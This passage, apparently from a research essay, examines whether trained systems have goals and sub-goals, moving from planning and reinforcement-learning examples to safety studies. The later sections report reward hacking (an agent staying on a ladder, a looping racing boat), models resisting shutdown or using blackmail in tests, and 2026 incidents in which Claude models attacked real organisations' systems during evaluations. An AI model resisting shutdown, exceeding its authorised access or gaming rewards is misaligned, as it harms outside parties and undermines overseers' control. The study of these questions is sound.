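### Where the views make different predictions

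The three views, and shard theory as a compromise, lead to different expectations about a system that seems to behave purposefully:

| Question | Goal as internal structure | Goal as response to change | Goal as summary of habits | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers redirect the system by editing one item inside it? | Yes, or it has no goal of its own | No prediction | No, an edit changes only some of its responses | In part, because there are several such items |
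| Does it find another means when something new blocks the usual one? | Yes, if its search covers the alternatives | Yes, or it lacks the goal | Only if a learned response happens to fit | Yes, if an active shard can plan |
| Does the same goal appear in very different contexts? | Yes, if the same objective guides the search there | Only as far as tests show it | Only as far as training produced similar behaviour | Often not, because different shards are active |

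The editing test addresses the dispute between realists and reductionists most directly. Damaging almost any part of a network changes its behaviour, so a successful edit has to do more than that. If researchers changed "school" to "harbour" in the taxi's network, and the taxi then drove competently to the harbour from streets where they had never tried the edit, separate habits would explain the result poorly. If the edit worked only near the school, the result would fit shard theory better.

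The second test needs a kind of obstacle that was absent from training. A taxi that has met hundreds of roadworks may have a habit for roadworks. If a flood closes the only bridge it has ever used and it finds a ferry, the reductionist can still attribute this to a very general heuristic, such as "look for another way across". But a system with enough such heuristics, combined to suit the destination, does much of what a planner does, and the difference between describing it as following heuristics and describing it as planning starts to disappear.

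The third test is easy to apply unfairly to a system that can do very little. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that "trying to win" predicts a chess program's legal moves and nothing else. The program doesn't set traps for weaker players, look for more games to win or react when its opponent breaks the rules. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, not because they lack goals. A program that can only output chess moves cannot look for another game, so its failure to do so is no evidence about whether it has goals. A fairer subject would be a language model trained on chess that can also send messages and edit files. The essay predicts that such a model would play well and show no desire to win outside the game.

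## Whether a task has one correct division into sub-goals

Asking whether a network has formed a task's sub-goals assumes that the task has some. The sub-goals in the nursery-school problem depended on the operators a programmer had chosen to write, though they seemed to belong to the task itself because each line on the goal stack followed from the line above. A program that can read all its goals may still divide a task badly.

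The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C is on top of A. A program has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. The goal seems to come already divided into two sub-goals, "A on B" and "B on C". Many early planners finished one sub-goal before starting the next, and here that means undoing finished work:

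| Order | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B; then A to table, B onto C; then A onto B again | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C; then B to table, C to table, A onto B; then A to table, B onto C; then A onto B again | 7 |
| Mixed | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

In the shortest plan, the first move prepares for "A on B", the second achieves "B on C" and the third returns to "A on B". Later planners could mix steps in this way. A simple planner could also find the short plan if given three sub-goals in the right order: "C on the table", "B on C", "A on B". So the division that helps the simple planner differs from the one stated in the goal, because it adds "C on the table".

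### Sub-goals from designers and from networks

Reinforcement learning has a widely used formalism for parts of a task. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action specified by the situations in which it may start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each situation. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, turns the knob, and stops when the door is open. The definition doesn't include a goal, but a designer can add one by giving a value to each situation in which the option may stop. The system then learns a policy that ends in high-value situations.

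Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, with eight options that each lead from a room to one of its hallways. When the final goal was in a hallway, a planner using these options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of calculation, while a planner using single steps had only reached the cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single steps as well as the hallway options. Single steps alone can produce equally good behaviour in the end, and extra options sometimes slow planning down. Treating the hallways as sub-goals can therefore help a planner, but the task doesn't require it. Sutton and colleagues assumed that the sub-goals were given and left open where they come from.

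Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning to Generate Subgoals for Action Sequences*, built a system that proposed its own sub-goals. One network moved a simulated animal in a straight line towards any chosen point in a square with an obstacle in the middle. A second network predicted how close the animal would get, from 0 for success to 1 for failure. A third took a start and a destination and learned to output points in between, so that the second network predicted 0 for every leg. If the obstacle was in the way, the third network had to find a point with a clear straight line to both the start and the destination. To decide how many sub-goals to use, Schmidhuber suggested trying none, then one, then two. These sub-goals depend on what the system can already do, since an animal that had learned to walk round the obstacle would need none for the same journey.

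### Two rooms and a doorway

Many later methods use a general criterion to look for sub-goals, but they don't all use the same one. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure". A small example shows how far the criteria can differ. A one-cell doorway connects two square rooms of four cells each, touching one cell in each room. An agent moves one cell at a time, but not diagonally.

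The eight room cells form 28 pairs. In 16 pairs the cells are in different rooms, and every path between them crosses the doorway. In the other 12 they are in the same room, and going by way of the doorway would be a detour. The doorway is a bottleneck, a small region that an agent must pass through to reach a larger one. One measure of this is betweenness, which Klissarov and colleagues give as

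b(v) = Σ w_st · σ_st(v) / σ_st.

The sum is over pairs of cells s and t. σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them, σ_st(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v, and w_st is the weight given to the pair. If every pair of room cells has a weight of 1, the doorway scores 16 and the cells on either side of it score 12.5. But if the agent never has to change rooms, the 16 pairs whose paths cross the doorway should have a weight of 0. The doorway then scores 0, and all eight room cells tie at 0.5. The usefulness of a bottleneck therefore depends on where the agent has to go as well as on the map.

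Another criterion is whether an agent can reuse its solution to one part of a task in many other tasks. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best division as the one that makes good behaviour easiest to discover across a given set of tasks. In a simulated world of rooms, an agent with ready-made routines for reaching doorways learned much faster than an agent with no routines, while an agent with routines for reaching corners learned more slowly than either.

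Reuse also depends on how much a sub-goal specifies. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) compare choosing what to specify to learning to ride a bicycle, where the rider tries to recreate the balance and speed of the first success but not the weather. When their agent sees something unusually new, it identifies the few image features that made it new, and its sub-goal is to reproduce only those. "Be at the doorway" is more reusable than "be at the doorway with the lamp on", although the agent may have found both at the same moment.

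However, a reusable sub-goal can leave out too much about the larger task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the best way to carry out a sub-task may depend on why the larger task called for it. For example, a taxi should charge its battery for ten minutes if a child is waiting, and for longer at the end of the day. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 2022) found that shortest-path routines to bottlenecks were less likely to help in planning than routines that still took account of the original reward along the way.

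Ease of planning is a third criterion. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) scores a set of sub-goals by the quality of the resulting plans minus the time spent searching for them, averaged over the tasks an agent may face. The result depends on how the agent searches. Breadth-first search examines cells in order of their distance from the start. To get from the far corner of one room to the far corner of the other, it has to examine 8 cells closer to the start than the target is. With the doorway as a sub-goal, it examines 4 cells to get there and then 7 more, for a total of 11, because the second search starts in the doorway and spreads into both rooms.

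Over all 16 journeys from the left room to the right, the search examines a total of 99 cells without the doorway as a sub-goal and 100 with it. So a planner that always uses the doorway as a sub-goal gains nothing, even though every journey passes through it. If the second search, from the doorway to the destination, can ignore the room the agent has just left, the total falls to 80.

Published examples show the same dependence. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports that using no sub-goals was best for one map with obvious bottlenecks, although people asked to place a bus stop on it overwhelmingly chose the bottlenecks. It also reports that in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the best three sub-goals for breadth-first search were a bottleneck and two positions next to it, while those for a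 search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance were evenly spaced bottlenecks.

Other methods would not always choose the doorway as a sub-goal. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown train a network on past wanderings with the loops removed, and count a sub-goal as good if it is on a shortest path and about halfway along. On a journey from the cell beside the doorway to the far corner of the other room, the doorway is only a quarter of the way, so the midpoint is inside that room.

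Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent that learns features that change slowly as it moves about. For each feature, it trains one option to raise the value and another to lower it. In the two rooms, the slowest-changing feature would be 0 in the doorway, rise towards the far corner of one room and fall towards the far corner of the other. The options would therefore lead through the doorway to the corners. Corners were poor sub-goals for Solway's agent, which had to learn short routes, but they suit an agent that needs to explore. These options push the agent in a direction but stop at random, so they have no fixed destination. The agent still set a record on a set of ten especially hard Atari games, among agents that learn from a single stream of experience.

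It is also unclear how large the steps should be. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no single step size was best at every distance. Coarse steps help an agent judge progress towards distant goals but blur the differences between nearby places.

### Crossing a doorway without aiming for it

An agent can cross the doorway on every trip without having it as a sub-goal. Suppose the agent has only a table with one number for each action in each cell, and it always takes the action with the highest number. It learns by a standard rule called Q-learning:

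Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Q(s, a) is the table's number for action a in cell s, r is the reward, s′ is the next cell, and α sets how fast the numbers change. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent receive a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner of the right room. After enough practice, the highest numbers in the cells along its route from the opposite corner are

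0.59, 0.66, 0.73, **0.81**, 0.90, 1.

The number in bold is for the doorway. Nothing else in the table distinguishes it from its neighbours, and the rule would produce the same series in a straight corridor. By contrast, an agent with a doorway option has a separate policy that leads to the doorway and stops there.

Some behavioural tests would miss this difference. If someone lifts the table-based agent over the wall, it won't go back to cross the doorway, because the table has numbers for every cell. It would therefore pass a simple version of the test for intended means and count as having the sub-goal. But if someone moves the reward to the agent's own room, the agent will keep leaving through the doorway until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the numbers. It will also keep walking into the doorway for a while if someone bricks it up.

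Correa and colleagues faced the same problem in people. They asked 806 participants to find their way around maps of eight locations and then to name the places they would use as sub-goals. In pilot studies, the sub-goals their theory predicted were also the places people visited most, so participants might have named places only because they remembered visiting them often. The researchers therefore added short trips that sent people to other places more often. Betweenness still predicted the answers to all three types of question better than the number of visits did.

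A sub-goal can also disappear from a learned system while the behaviour remains. Lintunen and Machado found that their agent seemed to favour options at the edge of what it had explored and single actions in familiar places. They interpret this as the agent gradually turning experience from its options into an ordinary policy. An agent like this might first use an option to cross a doorway, and later cross it much as the table-based agent does.

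### Relative or ill defined

A task's sub-goals can be identified only once someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each comes up, what the agent can already do, how it searches and what it should minimize. Even then, several divisions may be equally good, or it may be best not to divide the task at all. For example, *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) fixed a set of tasks and a number of options, then looked for options that would let a planner reach a good result in few decisions. The options it found seemed to lead to the entrances of rooms, and they performed as well as options designed by people.

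The correct division of a task into sub-goals can be very hard to find, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) proves that finding the smallest set of options that makes planning fast enough is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that probably no method can efficiently find the right options for all problems.

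A more serious objection is that someone has to choose the criterion, and different criteria give different sub-goals. A designer can choose one to suit the task, since a robot that must explore and a robot that must deliver parcels need different things. No one makes that choice for a trained network. Its training tasks are at least roughly known, but training may have favoured easy learning in one part of the network and quick decisions in another. The division that is best by a chosen criterion is therefore an unreliable guide to the division the network uses, if it uses one.

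A system's sub-goals need not be the best ones for its task. The planner that put A on B too early had "A on B" as a sub-goal, and Solway's slow learner had routines for reaching corners. So networks can have sub-goals even when a task has no single correct division. But the lack of a single division makes negative results harder to interpret, because a researcher who looks for the doorway sub-goal in a network and doesn't find it has ruled out only one way of dividing the task. Even in Sokoban, where boxes and targets suggest an obvious division, a network may have learned a different one.

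## Whether a sub-goal can be told apart from a final goal

A researcher who finds that a network does head for the doorway still has to ask whether the doorway is a final goal for the network or only a way to something else. In decision theory, the theory of rational choice, the difference is exact. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, explains it through a person who can give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. The person chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

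EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

The sum is over all possible outcomes. U(o) is the utility of outcome o, meaning how much the person values it, and P(o | a) is the probability of o after action a. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. If her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

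In this framework, final goals belong to the utilities, U, and sub-goals to the probabilities, P. Penicillin matters only through P, so its worth depends entirely on what the person believes. Someone who came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia would withhold it, even though U had not changed.

The formula in its simplest form has no sub-goals, because actions lead straight to outcomes. Sub-goals appear when a planner notices that some state B usually leads to the desired state C, however B comes about, and so can look for ways to reach B without thinking about C each time. Yudkowsky treats a sub-goal as a shortcut in the calculation, which can fail because some ways of reaching B may not lead to C. For example, a person who needs to get into a car to buy chocolate will not tear the door off with a steam shovel, although that would also get them in.

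A person can give up a final goal, so giving up a goal does not show that it was only a means. If saving the sister would somehow destroy the Earth, the person would let her die, even though her survival was a final goal. This is because utilities apply to complete outcomes, and "sister alive, Earth destroyed" has a very low utility.

### Means that outlive their purpose

A learned system may store only the product of the probability and the utility, which the formula keeps separate. Suppose a network stores just "give penicillin: 0.9". That number could come from a system that values the patient's life at 1 and expects penicillin to work nine times in ten, or from one that values injections for their own sake at 0.9. The two act alike until penicillin stops working. A system that had stored the probability and the utility separately could then recalculate as soon as it received that information,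 while one that had stored only their product would have to learn from failures. The table-based agent that kept leaving through the doorway after its reward had moved had likewise stored only a combined value.

People also have trouble telling sub-goals from final goals. Yudkowsky suspects that they do not store the whole history of how they came to value things, and have to reconstruct it by asking what they would do if the facts were different. For example, someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means to saving lives.

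The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that human goals divide into means and ends. He thinks people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them, and that these strategies become values that give rise to further strategies. He compares this to the genes for chlorophyll, which hardly ever change because so many later genes depend on them. Calling these genes the final goal of plant evolution would correctly predict that other genes will evolve to help pass them on. But evolution would replace the chlorophyll genes if it could do so without breaking everything that depends on them. Ngo would rather describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace.

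Others replied that some goals plainly are final. A person who eats spinach for their health will stop on learning that it isn't healthy, while a person who eats it for the taste needs no such belief. People also want chocolate even when they have a good reason to avoid it. A sub-goal rests on a belief that can be false, so it can be mistaken in a way that a taste can't. And if strategies always crystallised into final goals, people would grow to love any job they had done for long enough, but many never do.

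These positions are more compatible than they seem. The spinach test, an informal counterpart to the formal test for intended means, checks whether a goal now depends on the belief that it serves another goal, regardless of how it began. A fully crystallised strategy no longer depends on that belief, so it counts as final. The test also allows for degrees. The language model pursued the key mostly as a means, but it still fetched the key in 17% of runs when the key was useless. The test works only if the system learns that the belief is false. Someone who never learns that spinach is unhealthy will keep eating it, whether they eat it for their health or because they like it.

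### Rewards that mix means with ends

The reward can also turn a means into an end before training starts. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that learns what Alice likes from her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

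Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices do not account for this ambiguity. They show a person two short clips of behaviour and assume that the choice depends only on what happens in them, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and make enough comparisons, the learned reward for each state will differ from its value only by a constant. A state's value includes all the reward that a person expects to follow from it.

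Their main example has three states. In the common state, an agent gets no reward and waits, usually for a long time, for a chance to move to the means, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move to the end, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the end gives a reward of 100 and the average wait is 98 steps, so a round trip takes 100 steps. The table shows values relative to the common state, and its last column shows a reward made up of 95% true reward and 5% value.

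| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The means is worth almost as much as the end because the end is only one step away. Under the true reward, repeated round trips earn (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step, and staying at the means loses 1 per step, the worst result. Under the mixed reward, round trips earn (100 + 3.9)/100, or about 1.04 per step, and staying at the means earns 3.9. An agent that maximises the mixed reward will therefore go to the means and stay there forever. With these numbers, just over 2% value in the mixture is enough to cause this.

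The example requires that the agent can't return to the end often but can remain at the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment that meets both conditions, in which other researchers used a learned reward to train an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high when it was about to succeed. In an older case, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled through the same targets without finishing a lap.

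In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how designers can reward progress without this side effect, by adding rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Their method rewards changes of position, so going back subtracts what going forward added, and a loop yields no net gain.

The people who compared the clips saw climbing the ladder as a way to get the key, but the agent was rewarded simply for reaching the top rung. Reward does not automatically become a system's goal, but here the highest-scoring policy never went for the key, so training did not favor policies that linked the ladder to the key. If someone had removed the key from the game, the agent would presumably have stayed on the top rung.

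### The cake and the restaurant

When a sub-goal loses its link to a purpose, the system may lose restraints as well as the ability to stop. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that a sub-goal comes with restraints that a final goal lacks. Suppose a person's only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. They don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But they have no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a sub-goal. It would be a disaster if the oven melted just after they bought the cocoa, or if they broke the eggs in the rush to the shop, because they still need both to bake the cake.

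In their second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake, so baking the cake becomes a sub-goal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that any dish might need. Other chefs work in the same kitchen, so the chef also puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, free counters and money help with almost every dish. A chef whose final goal was the cake might seize them all, but a chef who serves the restaurant leaves them for whoever needs them and may even clear a counter for someone else.

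A system shows this kind of restraint only if it can check a sub-goal against the rest of its plan. Wentworth and Lorell think the restraint comes naturally with sub-goals, but the early planners that had to undo their own work on the tower of blocks had real sub-goals and lacked it. If a system can make this check, an observer can also recognise a sub-goal by what the system will spoil in pursuing it. For example, a taxi that charges its battery in order to take a child to school will leave the charger in time to get the child there.

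The essay then proposes a mind with no final goals. Its highest goals would have the same built-in restraints as the chef's goal of making a cake. The mind would avoid interfering with anything needed for a wide range of goals, so it would mostly stay out of other people's way. It would also keep its actions predictable and easy to inspect. Wentworth and Lorell see this as an outline of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

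Commenters objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. One predicted that a mind without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for nearly everything, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone else's aims. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the proposal concerns constraints on goals, not a team of agents. The constraints rule out turning the world into batteries if doing so would spoil the sub-goals of many different final goals. Any batteries the system did build would have to be easy for others to use.

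The same commenter then distinguished two ways to keep a sub-goal from doing damage. A planner can check each action against its final goal, if it has one, or it can take only local and reversible actions. The commenter expected such restrictions either to leave loopholes or to paralyse the system, which would have nobody in charge to ask. The reply was that the restrictions need not be rigid. They might work like property rights, if many different goals would lead to roughly the same rules about who may use what.

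Some objections were never fully answered. A restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which stops every chef's work for the restaurant's benefit. In a war or a police operation, the purpose is to disrupt someone else's plans. A system much more powerful than everyone else might not need to consider their plans. And a chef who takes care of the kitchen doesn't protect the cockroaches that live there. This last objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if the proposal works as intended. Constraints that protect what most goals need will protect people only as far as people, or the things they depend on, are useful for most goals. One participant concluded that designers would still have to specify whom the system should care about, though perhaps less precisely.

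### Survival and control

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain sub-goals would help with almost any final goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and power, self-improvement and keeping one's present goals. Whether a trained system would preserve its goals is a separate question.

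Geoffrey Hinton's warning is a version of this argument. In 2023, he worried that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own sub-goals, and expected a system to realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). By 2025, he predicted that smart systems will quickly develop the sub-goals of staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

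Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument about survival in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it preserves itself.
2. So agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

The claim that survival helps a system achieve its goal would be true even if no system ever acted on it. A thermostat would control the temperature better if nobody unplugged it, but it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it. Step 2 requires means-ends reasoning. A system has to represent that people could shut it down, work out that this would end its pursuit of the goal, and choose its actions accordingly. Hinton assumes this kind of reasoning when he expects a system to "realize" that control is useful.

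Thorstad adds that even a system that reasons this way may have several final goals. Suppose a robot values fetching coffee at 1 and complying with a request to shut down at 3. It will shut down when asked because complying is worth more to it, even though surviving would help it fetch coffee. The argument therefore needs a premise about which goals a system has and how much weight each carries. To support a warning about catastrophe, it needs a stronger premise, because a catastrophe would also ruin most final goals, including many unrelated to human welfare.

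Systems can also protect themselves without any such reasoning. The CoinRun agent dodged enemies because training had favoured the habit. A language model may protect itself because it has learned from many stories in which people and machines resist death. Marklund and colleagues describe a system that people want to shut down, but whose learned reward function gives a small reward for each step towards shutdown. The system could then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward. Fourie uses a distinction from Aristotle to separate cases like these. Some means are necessary for an end, as survival is for a long task, while other behaviour only resembles the pursuit of a means and results from a chance combination of training, instructions and surroundings.

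### Models that kept working

In 2025 Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some language models interfered with their own shutdown while solving a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the study, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, as Thorstad recounts. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

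Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test, run mainly on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Each row below covers 1,000 trials.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
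| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also ended all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well in their version of the test. They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and its written reasoning showed uncertainty about which came first and, often, about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Schlatter and colleagues likewise attribute the resistance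 to the unfinished task rather than a wish to survive.

A critic replied that this was no alternative to the argument about convergent sub-goals, because a system that stays on to finish its task is doing exactly what the argument predicts, and that the instructions had merely outweighed that reasoning this time. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow claim, that a model protects itself when its present task requires it, from a general claim, that it protects itself whatever the task. The results fit the narrow claim but are not evidence for the general one. The critic found this only slightly reassuring, since a system that concluded anew in every session that survival was useful would behave much like one that always valued it. The researcher considered the difference crucial, because people who can set a system's goal for each session in plain words can also set limits that override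 it.

The "misread instruction" and "sub-goal" explanations are therefore compatible here. The model misjudged which instruction took priority, and staying on then helped it follow the one it had chosen. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this, because the model stopped trying to stay on once the answers were submitted and staying on had no further use. But a trained habit of working until a task is finished would also end with the task. To separate the two, researchers could tell a model partway through its work that another system will finish the problems and submit the answers. If staying on was a sub-goal, the model should accept the shutdown, while a habit of persistence would keep it going.

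A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* raised a harder case from Anthropic's tests of whether models would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same aims. Some reasoned that losing them must be bad for the company, some distrusted the description of the new model, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much each reason contributed. It later concluded that Claude models were continuing a dramatic story as a fictional AI might. If so, the behaviour was a learned pattern, and survival did not serve any goal.

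A finding from the University of California is also easier to explain as a learned pattern than as a sub-goal. Fortune (2026) reports that models in the study acted to protect other models from shutdown, although another model's survival would not ordinarily help with the task. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, even strangers.

### The security incidents of 2026

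The shutdowns in these tests were staged, but in 2026 Claude models did real harm while pursuing assigned tasks. Anthropic had given them security exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In four incidents they broke into or attacked the systems of real organisations. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

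In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and thought the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew part of that explanation and found that the models had been reckless, with reasoning biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

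The models' steps can be called sub-goals in a fairly ordinary sense, since each was meant to bring them closer to the hidden information. In a narrow sense, the models did what Hinton predicted, because they gained control of computers to achieve something else. But there was no sign that they gathered control for later use.

To find out what had driven the behaviour, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original records after changing what the models had just read:

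| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a long-established real company | Acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |
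| An internal research model | Permission to give up without penalty if the exercise was broken | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its original target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Misreading the instructions explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it mostly held back once it was clear that it lacked permission. It was still careless, because it hardly ever considered who had authorised the attack, and when researchers asked, it acknowledged every time that no one had.

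The internal research model behaved more like a system with a sub-goal. It began searching for other targets when its original one became unreachable, and stopped when it could end the task in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise during the incident itself, after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the set-up prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and attacked outside systems between attempts. A system that valued breaking in for its own sake would not have kept trying to quit.

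Mythos 5 fits neither description well. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence it had encountered, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that they were real changed what it said but had no clear effect on what it did. When told unambiguously that they were real, it stopped following its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

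The most telling result is that the reminder lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 as the model's own activity piled up after it. A planner that compared its options afresh at each step would give the instruction the same weight three turns later, because nothing about the task had changed. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. It looks more like a habit of continuing than a conclusion about means and ends. But the model also chose complicated steps towards a distant result over many hours, which a simple habit could not do. Perhaps the model really was planning, but out of habit never reconsidered whether to go on.

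Anthropic looked in training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Mild versions of the bias appeared but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against reward steadily strengthening them.

One comparison shows that training can change the tendency. Anthropic had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training in which a task is impossible and the model earns reward only for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. The researchers later trained another copy from a version saved midway through training, using more exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the saved version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new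 copy about 2.8. These scores fit a trained habit of persistence, but they would also fit a planner that had learned to give less weight to finishing the task.

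## What has been found inside trained networks

The scores for Mythos 5 measure only what the model wrote and did. Researchers can sometimes learn more by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The most detailed results come from small networks that play games.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network many times, record its activations, label each record with the fact they are interested in, and look for a rule that predicts the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score,

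score_k = w_k · g,

and picks the answer with the highest one. Here g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe has learned for that answer.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the taxi's network computes two numbers at every junction, and both are 1 before a left turn and −1 before a right turn. The first number controls the steering, but no later part of the network uses the second. A probe trained on the second number will predict every turn, even though changing that number has no effect on the steering.

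A probe may also compute the answer itself. A large probe given the whole map and the destination can learn to find a route, so its success does not show that the network had already selected one. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes trained only on the network's raw input.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activations and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. They can erase activations, replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching), or add the probe's weights w_k to push the network towards answer k. A fair test also compares the results with those of random changes of the same size.

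### The maze and the cheese

An early attempt to find a goal in this way used one of the mazes from the research on goal misgeneralization. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Using three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, they correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

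About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which works like a rough map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The network's preferred move there changed in 40% of mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

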